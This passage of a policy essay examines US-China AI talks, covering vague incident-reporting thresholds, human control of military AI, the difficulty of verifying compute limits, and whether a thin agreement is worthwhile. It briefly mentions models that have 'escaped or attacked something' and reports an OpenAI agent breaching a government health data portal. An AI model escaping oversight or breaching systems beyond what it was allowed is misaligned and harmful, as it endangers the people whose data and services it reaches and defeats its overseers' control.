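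Xi's bargaining power in these years came largely from rare earths, and he did not need a veto at home to use it. The talks therefore do not support Putnam's claim. They are also a poor test of it, because the leaders bargained over trade, Taiwan and Iran at the same meetings, and either could have accepted less on AI to get more on another issue.

### Vague promises and how to check them

Vague wording makes an agreement easier to ratify because each government can explain it differently at home. Suppose American officials want both countries to report any AI incident that causes more than $100 million in damage, but Chinese officials will report only those above $1 billion. Both can still promise to report "serious incidents". If an agent then causes $300 million in damage, the United States will expect a warning that China never agreed to send, and neither government will be able to prove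 that anyone broke the agreement.

The understanding on military AI has the same weakness. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have not explained what counts as a major military action or how much human involvement is enough. If an officer approved 60 machine-selected targets an hour, with one minute for each, and never rejected any, a government could still truthfully say that a human made every decision. To check that claim, a foreign inspector would need access to military systems that neither country is likely to open.

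Incident warnings depend on companies, since they are usually the first to know when a model has escaped or attacked something. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to require its major developers to report serious incidents to their own government. The two governments would then need a common threshold for passing reports on. In the United States, only states such as California and New York so far require developers to report serious incidents. Reporting is harder for developers of open-weight models, because they may never learn what a customer's copy did on a private computer.

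A limit on AI development would be much harder to verify than a warning system. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), governments would have to ban training above a set amount of computing power, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They would also have to restrict research that makes training cheaper, and let rival countries check all of this. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI development.

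Developers would have to help with nearly every part of such a scheme. They know which jobs their chips are running, and they employ many of the people who could recognise a disguised training run. They would also worry about exposing trade secrets to a rival country's inspectors. Barnett suggests that if the governments did not trust the monitoring equipment, they could switch off the chips and let inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. Companies would then also lose the income from running their existing models.

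Delay makes verification harder. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but only a few can run the finished model, and nobody can prove to a rival that they have deleted every copy. Barnett also cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train today, it would take about 10^25 after two years at the slower rate and less than 3 × 10^22 at the faster one. Inspectors would then have to watch far smaller groups of chips.

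### Whether a thin agreement is better than none

The best argument for the incident channel is that it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Without a quick explanation, the victim country might assume the other had attacked on purpose. The danger is realistic. After the Hugging Face break-in, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

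Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits. On this view, the realistic alternative to a thin agreement was no agreement, and regular meetings could build the trust needed for stricter rules.

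But the channel cannot help until it is staffed. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention the channel.

Critics can also argue that the talks let both leaders look responsible while they continue to race. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Five days after Xi left Washington, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. If Barnett is right about how quickly verification becomes harder, a year of talks without definitions would make any eventual agreement harder to verify.

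There is still no good evidence that the talks have replaced other action. Such evidence would require an official or legislator to cite the talks as a reason to delay a domestic rule. Trump objected to regulation because it could end the United States' lead and destroy "trillions of dollars of value", and he would have held both objections without the talks. The agreement is probably worth having because it took so little to reach, but it does not yet restrain either country.

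No frontier developer is known to have changed its safety framework or usage policy because of the talks. OpenAI's first restrictions after the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's commitments to the Commerce Department both came before the September agreement. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. If they do, developers might have to adopt a common test, but neither government has published one.
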